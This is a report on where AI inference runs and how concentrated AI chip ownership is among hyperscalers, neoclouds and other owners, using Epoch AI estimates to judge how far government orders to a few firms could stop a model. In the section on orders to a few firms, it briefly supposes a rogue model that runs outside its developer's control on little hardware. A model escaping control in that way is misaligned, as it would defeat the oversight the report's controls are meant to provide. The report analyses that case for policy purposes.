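# Where AI inference runs: large clouds, GPU rental markets and consumer hardware, and what the split means for controls

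## What it takes to run a trained model, and who supplies the machines

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developer first trains it by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, until the predictions are good. The weights can then stay fixed, and anyone with a copy of them, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Every chatbot answer requires inference, and so does each step taken by an AI agent, a program in which a model works through a longer task with little supervision.

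Inference runs on physical machines, which have owners, use electricity and occupy a location. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argued in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that this makes computing hardware easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. A supplier can refuse to supply a chip to a particular customer, whereas restricting access to data, an algorithm or a finished model is much harder. Their main evidence was that training advanced systems took tens of thousands of chips, which nobody could acquire or use inconspicuously. It is less clear how far the argument applies to inference, because that depends on how inference uses hardware and who has it.

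### Weights, tokens and memory

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example of how large a trained model can be. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts about one trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at four bits each. A file of that size fits on an ordinary disk, but running the model at a useful speed is harder than storing it, because the processor needs the weights again for every piece of text it produces.

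Those pieces are tokens, each a word or part of one. Requests tend to have much more input than output. Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, showing that the average request had around 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. The input is everything the model has to work from, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far.

The processor is usually a GPU (originally a graphics chip) or another accelerator, a chip that does many multiplications at once. Each accelerator has its own fast memory. The model's weights have to fit in that memory, across several chips if necessary, and the chips have to be able to read them quickly.

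Inference then runs in two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for each token in a "KV cache" so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model and another read of the cache. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic with each weight it fetches, so the chip's arithmetic capacity limits its speed. Decode for a single user uses each weight only once per fetch, so the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for memory (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). Because the two stages have different bottlenecks, data centres often run them on separate machines. A personal computer for AI work usually has to run both, according to *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for such a machine.

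Serving many people at once eases the memory problem. A server can decode for hundreds of users together, reading each weight from memory once per step and using it to compute every user's next token. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this shared read to a single warehouse trip that fills many orders. The server reads the same amount of weight data however many users share it, so each token gets cheaper as users join.

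The gain from adding users is limited because each one adds arithmetic and a separate cache that the chip must read. Epoch AI's idealised formulas give estimates for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, 100 simultaneous users would get about 109,000 tokens a second between them, and 870 users about 667,000. Beyond that, adding users makes everyone wait longer without raising the rack's total. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, a typical length for coding agents, the total stops rising at about 130 users. Real racks do worse than the formulas predict. Fitting the full model to measured runs lowered the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. An operator also has to choose between cheap tokens and fast ones. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) works out this trade-off for several popular models.

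So a site with steady demand from many users pays less per token than the owner of a machine that serves one person, because the owner's hardware sits partly idle. The owner can still run the same model.

Chips differ so much that the computing power of different sites is usually compared in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset, computes H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is a little misleading for inference because it measures arithmetic, while decode spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Two sites with equal H100e can therefore produce quite different numbers of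 tokens.

### Why inference can run where training cannot

The chips in a training run all work on the same set of weights and must keep exchanging results, so a slow chip or link holds up the rest. Inference is much easier to split up, because one user's conversation does not depend on another's and two copies of a model never need to communicate. Epoch AI can therefore estimate world capacity by multiplying what one rack can do by the number of racks (about 27,000 of the GB200 type and 21,000 of its successor, the GB300, at the end of 2025). The same method would not show how large a model those racks could train together.

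Separate copies of a model can run independently, but when a model is too big for one chip, the chips that share a copy have to exchange results for every token, so they need fast links. This makes a trillion-weight model hard to spread across home computers on ordinary internet connections. It can run in a rented room on one machine with fast links between its chips, and smaller models need far less hardware.

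A deal from May 2026 suggests that inference can run on hardware that is poorly suited to training. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI had filled with more than 220,000 GPUs of several types. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had acquired xAI in February. Anthropic said it would use the capacity mainly to relax usage limits for its customers, which means inference. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that the mix of chips made the site a poor place to train xAI's own model, Grok, though Tom's Hardware is partly guessing at motives. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report of delays and chip mismatches when SpaceX tried to link the site to its other data centres. If the technical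 account is right, a cluster that worked poorly for training still rented for $1.25 billion a month to a tenant that wanted it for inference.

Colossus 1 is also very large, so it is evidence about mixed hardware but not much evidence about small hardware. The argument about small sites rests on the point above that the smallest useful unit of inference is whatever holds one copy of the model. This weakens one of the strongest parts of the case for hardware controls, since a handful of chips is much easier to overlook than tens of thousands. However, Heim and colleagues point out that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. That traffic helps observers find a busy commercial service, but it would help less with a machine that handles a few requests an hour.

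### Who supplies the machines

Most of the world's AI computing power belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They put it to several uses. Google, for example, uses its chips to train and run the models of its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, and to power features in products such as Search, and it rents chips to outside customers. Epoch AI considers it quite unclear how these uses rank across the hyperscalers. All five except Meta are established cloud providers, and their clouds also offer ready-made access to models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

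Neoclouds are smaller cloud firms that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest is CoreWeave, whose customers include OpenAI and Meta. Inference platforms run models for customers, often on chips rented from a cloud. Together AI, for instance, runs open-weight models and charges by the token, so its customers don't have to manage chips.

A GPU marketplace matches people who have GPUs to rent out with people who want to use them. On Vast.ai, the hosts range from data centres to individuals. A decentralised compute network does something similar through a shared protocol, usually with a blockchain for payment. One example is Akash Network, where providers bid for customers' jobs. Some inference needs no outside supplier because the user owns the machine. A desktop computer with a gaming GPU can run many smaller models.

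These categories overlap, and some firms fit none of them well. SpaceX, for example, develops models and owns data centres, which it now rents to two of its competitors.

Renting and re-renting make it harder to tell who supplies the machines than a list of owners would suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and rents them to its own customers. Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that CoreWeave would supply capacity to Google's cloud unit, which would sell it to OpenAI.

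The chain of suppliers can be even longer. Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board, leases computing equipment to a subsidiary of xAI. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its 2026 share offering, lists three such leases, with payments totalling about $20.2 billion. Google has agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs in data centres operated by the xAI side of SpaceX, for $920 million a month from October 2026, according to Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*. Google wants them for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. Its spokesperson spoke of "bridge capacity" in a statement reproduced in Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*.

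If an insurance company's staff put a question to Gemini Enterprise, Valor could own the chip that processes it, SpaceX could operate the chip, and Google would sell the service to the insurer. Each of these links exists, but this exact chain is unconfirmed, because SpaceX's description of the leases does not match Valor's equipment to particular tenants. If a government wanted to stop a model, each party could do something different. Valor owns equipment but presumably does not run it day to day. SpaceX can cut the power or the network connection. Google decides which model it offers and to whom, and only the insurer is sure to know what the answer is for.

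### What an order to a few firms could reach

In this report, an inference control is a rule or order that limits who may run which model, on what hardware or at what scale. Examples are an order to cloud firms to stop serving a particular model and a rule that nobody may rent more than a certain number of chips without proof of identity. How such orders work depends heavily on what cloud providers can see and what the law requires of them.

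Coverage and displacement determine how much a control achieves. Coverage is the share of usable inference capacity that the control reaches. A chip that cannot hold the model, or is busy with other work, does not count as usable. Displacement is the movement of blocked work to capacity that the control does not reach.

A control that covers most capacity may still stop little work, because the work can move to machines it doesn't cover. Suppose there are 100 units of usable capacity and a control covers 80 of them. If the blocked model was using 50 units, at most 20 units of that work can move elsewhere, and at least 30 must stop. If it was using one unit, all of its work can move. Controls therefore have the most effect on work that is large compared with the capacity they leave uncovered. Even work that can move may land on machines with few users and cost more per token, and some of it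 will then stop because nobody wants to pay.

If a government ordered five or six firms, such as the hyperscalers and CoreWeave, to stop a model from running, a commercial service with millions of users would have trouble finding enough computing capacity elsewhere. The hardest model to stop would be a rogue one, which runs outside the control of its developer and any authorised operator. It has no paying users to serve, so it might need only a small amount of hardware, and it could keep running even if its tokens were slow and expensive to produce.

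## How much AI computing power the largest firms own

Chip makers rarely disclose exactly how many AI chips they sell, and their customers rarely disclose how many they buy, so any figure for who owns the world's AI computing power is an estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The ownership data stop at the end of 2025. Newer data on chip sales give some idea of what has happened since, but they don't show who owns the chips.

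The 71% sets a rough upper limit on what an order to five firms could cover, so it matters how solid the number is.

### From revenue to chips

Most of the world's AI computing power comes from Nvidia chips. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells, but it reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter. That revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the three quarters after that. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate the number of chips sold. According to its *Methodology* for chip sales, it subtracts the small part that comes from software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price.

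Prices are the model's least certain input. Reported prices for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, depending on the year, the buyer and whether the price includes part of a server. For 2024, the model uses an assumed price of $25,000 to $32,000.

Nvidia's shipment figures provide one good check on the model's estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, both excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Since a Blackwell chip counts for roughly 2.5 H100e, the model's total was about 850,000 H100e too low, or around 5% of the world total at the time, which is decent for a method that starts from revenue.

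Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which handles their production. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion, including around $13 billion from custom processors. Google probably accounted for $12 billion of that. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the estimated production cost, which gives about $4,100 for one recent model and $12,000 for the newest.

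Such estimates can be far off without help from the company. Epoch's researchers first put the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, based mostly on evidence about its data centres. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The difference equals about 700,000 H100e, more than SpaceX's xAI subsidiary owned at the end of 2025. For Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, the counts come from other analysts, who disagree. Most put 2024 production of its main chip at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000.

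The next step is to convert chips to H100e by comparing their peak speed with the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100e.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, and the uncertainties compound. The researchers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, running the whole calculation thousands of times with a random value for each input, drawn from the range they consider plausible. They report the median result as the headline figure and use the 5th and 95th percentiles as the bounds of the confidence interval. For most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's TPUs total almost 4 million H100e, with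 an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

Even with an interval that wide, ownership shares are much less uncertain than chip counts. The five firms' share would fall from 71% to about 70% if the TPU total were at the bottom of its range, and rise to about 72% if it were at the top. An error in Nvidia's total would change the share even less, because it would raise or lower nearly everyone's holdings together.

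### From chips to owners

Custom chips are easy to assign to an owner because, through 2025, Google owned all the TPUs and Amazon owned all the Trainiums. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia often sells them through server makers, so the direct buyer is not the firm that ends up using them.

Nvidia has told investors that "large cloud service providers" ultimately accounted for around 50% of its data-centre revenue in several quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership takes this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and estimates that adding Meta raises the share to about 60%.

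Dividing this total between the firms takes more judgement. Bloomberg analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company. The researchers averaged these with another firm's estimates, converted them to shares of data-centre revenue, and adjusted those that looked wrong. For example, they raised Meta's share to about 13% because, if it had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, despite the enormous AI build-out. Oracle had little analyst coverage, so its 7–8% share is based largely on its capital spending, which was about half of Meta's and went mostly on computing equipment.

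The model also corrects for bulk discounts. If the hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, they get (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, the correction raises their chip counts by 3–6%.

I would trust the total for the five more than the split between them.

Nvidia's own statements establish the five firms' total computing power, but the figures for each firm rely on a few analysts. Only the total matters for an order addressed to all five.

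Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave's fleet separately because the company discloses unusually useful data. CoreWeave ended 2024 with 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity. It ended 2025 with 850 megawatts but gave no new GPU count. Epoch AI calculates how much power each type of chip needs, including its share of the server, and assumes that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. On that basis, the extra 490 megawatts would power about 247,000 more GPUs, bringing the working fleet to about 781,000 H100e. Chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed raise the total to about 852,000. As a check, renting out the estimated fleet at typical prices would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

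The estimate for xAI comes from tracking its two large data centres in the Memphis area, which had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

### How far a short list of firms reaches

Customers had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google had about 5 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports the figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle from the same dataset. Dividing each firm's holdings by the 20 million gives these approximate shares:

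| Owner | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Cumulative share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 42% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 55% |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 66% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 75% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 | 78% |
| Chinese owners, official purchases | just over 1 | 83% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 | 100% |

The sixth and seventh firms together add about seven percentage points. The table lists no other individual companies, and each further point takes many more firms.

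The percentages are approximate. An earlier summary by Epoch AI put the five firms' share at about two-thirds, so the figures could be revised by several points. The table also counts chips sold, and a chip can take months after its sale is recorded to start running in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If some owners install chips faster than others, shares of working capacity will differ from shares of chips bought.

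### Chinese owners and smuggled chips

Chinese companies officially owned just over 5% of the total, and their share has been falling. Epoch AI doesn't split this figure by company. The figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those belong to the cloud provider. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, after tighter US export controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales.

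It also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e entered China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

The researchers' final estimate combines the results of two methods. The first starts with cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which total about 282,000 H100e. The researchers discounted these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, allowing for chips that bypass vendors, and gives 700,000.

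The two methods give fairly similar results, but both have little data for their most important input. For the first method, that input is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Earlier estimates from other groups fall in the same range, but this adds limited support because the estimates are not fully independent. The think tank CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure as its starting point for 2025, and Epoch's grey-market calculation follows CNAS's approach.

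Trade records provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the largest alleged smuggling case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. Because this estimate covers only one country, it is consistent with a total well above the bottom of the range, but it can't confirm the median.

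Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, and that most passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud firms. On that assumption, the smuggled chips are already included in the table's last row, and the median estimate would account for about a fifth of that row.

### Who owns the rest

A short list of firms would miss the computing power in the last row, and less is known about it than about the other rows. Most of it is Nvidia hardware, which makes up roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power. Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown but thinks neoclouds may own most of it. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, including Lambda, Nebius and Nscale.

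CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. CoreWeave has an interest in the claim, and it isn't clear that the comparison was in H100e. If it holds in H100e, those 15 firms together own less than 0.85 million, which is at most a quarter of the remainder. An order to 22 firms (the seven in the table plus these 15) would then reach at most about 82% of the world's computing power. At least 2.5 million H100e would still belong to smaller neoclouds, neoclouds outside the US and Europe, and owners that aren't clouds.

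Much of the unlisted quarter is probably outside the US. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that foreign governments support to build up their own countries' AI capacity, and these brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. The main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Governments promote the projects, but companies generally own them, and many of those companies are neoclouds. If sovereign projects had the same 15% share of all Nvidia chips, they would make up more than half of the unlisted quarter. Their real share is likely somewhat lower, since this business was plausibly smaller before 2025.

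According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the remaining owners include companies that want their own hardware for privacy or control, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Tesla, for instance, reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Owners like these don't normally rent chips to strangers, so the last row is larger than the capacity a new customer could rent.

### Whether the shares hold for inference

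H100e measures arithmetic, so it can be a poor guide to inference speed. For example, the H200's main advantage over the H100 is its memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80, but the dataset puts both chips in the same category. Epoch AI notes that the conversion is most accurate for training.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to its *AI chips* page. The H100e rating evidently understates how useful newer hardware is for inference, so firms that bought recently have more inference capacity than the table shows. It is hard to tell whether the hyperscalers' capacity is understated more than other firms', because the ownership model assumes that they buy the same mix of Nvidia chips as other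 customers outside China.

A different measure could change the ranking of individual firms a lot. Google's lead, in particular, depends on how much computing power a TPU is assumed to provide relative to an Nvidia chip. The five firms' combined share would change less. If every TPU provided only half its H100e rating for inference, the five would still own about 68% of the total.

The dataset also omits some hardware altogether, and the most important omission for this report is gaming GPUs. Each million H100e of hardware added outside the five firms would lower their share by about three percentage points, so the effect depends on how much consumer hardware is usable. The dataset also leaves out some chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, and counting those would raise the five firms' share. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips.

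Meta owns more than a tenth of the world's AI computing power but isn't an established cloud provider. An order to stop renting chips to a certain kind of user would not affect a firm that doesn't rent any out. Removing Meta from both the hyperscalers' total and the world total lowers the hyperscalers' share to about 68%. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business, and taking out the other half as well lowers the share to roughly 62%. This is a rough guide to the rental market, since the other firms also keep some of their chips for internal use.

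A firm can start renting out chips quickly, though. At the end of 2025 xAI's data centres mainly served xAI, and in 2026 SpaceX made deals with Anthropic and Google. Meta could do the same with hardware it already has, so it would be risky to leave it off a list of regulated firms because it isn't a cloud provider.

### Whether ownership will concentrate further

The hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, but there are signs that the rise may not continue. Nvidia said that its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers brought in slightly over 50% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and that its other customers led growth. Revenue grew by 22% over the previous quarter. If the five customers' share fell from 60% to the 53% that Epoch AI uses for the January quarter, their purchases grew by only about 8%, while everyone else's grew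 by more than 40%. The 60% is an assumption, because Nvidia gave no figure for the previous quarter, and the gap would be smaller if the earlier share was lower.

One quarter isn't a trend, but Nvidia has reason to want it to become one, since it invests in neoclouds partly to stop a few powerful buyers from dominating its market. The hyperscalers may also run short of cash. Their combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. They can borrow, but it would be harder to keep raising spending by 70% a year.

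Nvidia's figures also exclude the hyperscalers' own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. That is two-fifths of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. Most of these chips probably went to Google, which would push the five firms' share back up.

Anthropic will own some of them, however. It ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts this to about 600,000 chips, or roughly 1.4 million H100e. If the deliveries go to plan, Anthropic will own more computing power than CoreWeave did at the end of 2025. CoreWeave expects to double its power capacity during 2026, and SpaceX plans to expand its second Memphis site to about 1.4 million H100e.

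The five hyperscalers' share may therefore stop rising while ownership stays about as concentrated as before. Much of any share they lost would go to a few other very large firms, which a government could handle by adding two or three names to its list. A shift towards dozens of sovereign projects and small neoclouds would be much harder to handle, and Nvidia's remark about its other customers could describe either shift.

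Because the world's stock of AI computing power is growing, the amount outside the five largest firms would rise each year even if their share stayed the same. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, from nearly 7 million H100e to 20 million. If the five firms owned at least 63% at the start of that year, everyone else had at most 2.5 million H100e. By the end of the year, everyone else had 5.8 million. A small user needs the same number of chips however large the world's stock becomes, so such a user can find it easier to get capacity outside the largest firms even while those firms' share is rising.

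## How much inference is served, and by whom

Estimates of how much computing power each large AI developer uses and counts of the tokens that companies process are better evidence of who serves how much inference than shares of chip ownership are. Chip owners also rent chips out, train models on them and use them to rank advertisements.

### What the largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column shows who owned most of the chips.

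| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported of the first four. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet grew with the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. As a check, OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 implies 1.64 million H100e at typical rental prices, very close to the estimate from power. For 2024, the same check gives 506,000 H100e from spending against 384,000 from power, so the close match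 for 2025 may be partly luck.

The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI could be biased about a competitor, and the number fits poorly with Anthropic's reported cloud bill, which was only 42% of OpenAI's. The mismatch may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Two Amazon campuses that probably serve mainly Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, and Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above one million H100e is believable.

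The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips. Epoch AI starts with Google's 5 million H100e, assumes that about 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. Half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, but DeepMind's share can't be calculated from that because the cloud half includes Gemini services for companies, which count as DeepMind's. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of DeepMind's share involves a lot of guesswork.

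OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, so it had about 850,000 H100e to serve around a billion people. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, so its inference probably ran on fewer than 600,000 H100e. Together, the two companies served their customers with roughly a tenth of the world's working AI chips.

Inference may take a larger share now. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) claims that inference uses about two-thirds of all AI computing power, up from one-third in 2023. Activant is an investment firm with a thesis about inference companies, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic unless other users do much less research or the balance shifted quickly in 2026, which is possible. Activant also reports that more than half of CoreWeave's fleet now serves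 inference.

These estimates treat models sold through the large clouds inconsistently. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI probably leaves the chips used for this out of OpenAI's total, and including them could raise that total by up to a quarter. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, but Epoch AI includes the chips used for this in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. Those chips make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. In both cases the developer may have no operational control over the chips. A government that wanted to stop one of these models from running would therefore need to reach the cloud provider as well as the developer.

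### What the rest of the chips do

The five developers had about 6.1 million H100e between them, which is 38–51% of the 12 to 16 million that were running worldwide.

Some of the remainder has a known use. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta uses about 800,000 H100e to run the large models that select posts and advertisements on its platforms. Google's internal work outside DeepMind, including advertising, uses perhaps 700,000. Subtracting these and the capacity used for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud still leaves something like 4 to 8 million H100e without a known use.

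Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of this remainder. It suggests that the chips are used by smaller language-model developers, by companies running open-weight models, and for image, video, biology and robotics models. Microsoft and Amazon may also use many of them for their own AI projects. The unknown use matters for controls because seven firms own nearly all the chips behind the five largest developers, and a short list would name those firms. The chips that such a list would miss are mostly in the remainder.

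OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the share left for everyone else may shrink. If the two companies quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. Their buying has probably helped raise GPU rental prices by around 30% in 2026. Anyone whose work was blocked by a large cloud would have to compete for chips in the same market.

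### Counting tokens

Token counts measure how much inference a developer has served, rather than how much its computing power would allow. In the clearest such count, Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. That is about 1.2 billion tokens a second.

Much of this traffic doesn't come from chatbots. Google's AI summaries in Search have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, and each summary requires a model to read web pages and write a few sentences. Google's model APIs, which let other companies' software use its models, processed 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026. If the 3.2 quadrillion tokens include these, API traffic made up about a quarter of the total. Google's own developers used another 3%.

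Google's API traffic slightly more than tripled in about nine months. It rose from 10 billion tokens a minute to 16 billion in one quarter, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and had reached 32 billion by the third-quarter call, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute on its APIs when GPT-5.4 was its current model. That figure excludes ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users at the time.

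Anthropic's traffic has to be estimated from one customer's usage. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that Meta provides 3–5% of Anthropic's business, and Meta was using 70 trillion tokens a month in February. If all those tokens came from Claude and Meta paid the same average price as other customers, Anthropic would be processing 1.4 to 2.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or roughly 0.5 to 0.9 billion a second. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, so this range is a guide only to the order of magnitude.

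Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide, or about 5 billion a second. Google would then account for about a quarter of all traffic. A summary of Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy* on an investment-industry forum gives a figure of over 30 quadrillion a month, more than twice as high. Growth could explain the difference, since Epoch AI says Exponential View's count has been growing about tenfold a year, a rate at which traffic more than doubles in four months. The lower figure better matches the company data from spring 2026, but it could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

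Differences in what is counted can change the total even more than differences in date. The American Bazaar quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the average person in the world now uses about 100,000 tokens a month. For 8 billion people, that is 0.8 quadrillion tokens a month, a quarter of what Google alone reports. Altman may have counted only the tokens that models write, or only OpenAI's.

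### Input, output and the world's capacity

Google's total of 1.2 billion tokens a second very likely includes both the tokens its models read (input) and the tokens they generate (output). If a typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, one token in nine is output, and Google's models generate about 130 million tokens a second. For a coding agent that reads 25,000 tokens to generate 1,000, the share is one in 26.

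Output tokens take more of a chip's time than input tokens because the model generates them one at a time. An agent may also send the same long document or conversation with every step. The provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them, so the repeated input takes much less computation but is still included in the token count.

Epoch AI's capacity estimate counts output alone. The researchers ask how many tokens a second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, both from the Blackwell generation, could have written at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The result depends heavily on the length of the requests:

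| Input and output per request | Output tokens a second | Input and output together |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

The last column shows Epoch AI's output figures multiplied by the total length of a request. Output falls by a factor of 40 between the first row and the last, but the total falls by a factor of less than three, because chips serving long requests spend much of their time processing input.

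The range from 0.5 to 20 billion covers three kinds of work, and each row has its own uncertainty. The estimate assumes that every chip sits in a rack of 72, each user gets at least 35 tokens a second, and every rack always has enough users. It also assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. This raises a rack's output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The correction for real-world losses is based on 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. In those runs the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

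Epoch AI compares Exponential View's 5 billion tokens a second with these output figures and concludes that the chips could serve all the world's traffic, at least when requests are short or medium. If the 5 billion includes input, as Google's count probably does, the chips would have even more spare capacity. The traffic would take about 3% of the Blackwell chips' capacity with short or medium requests and 8% with long ones.

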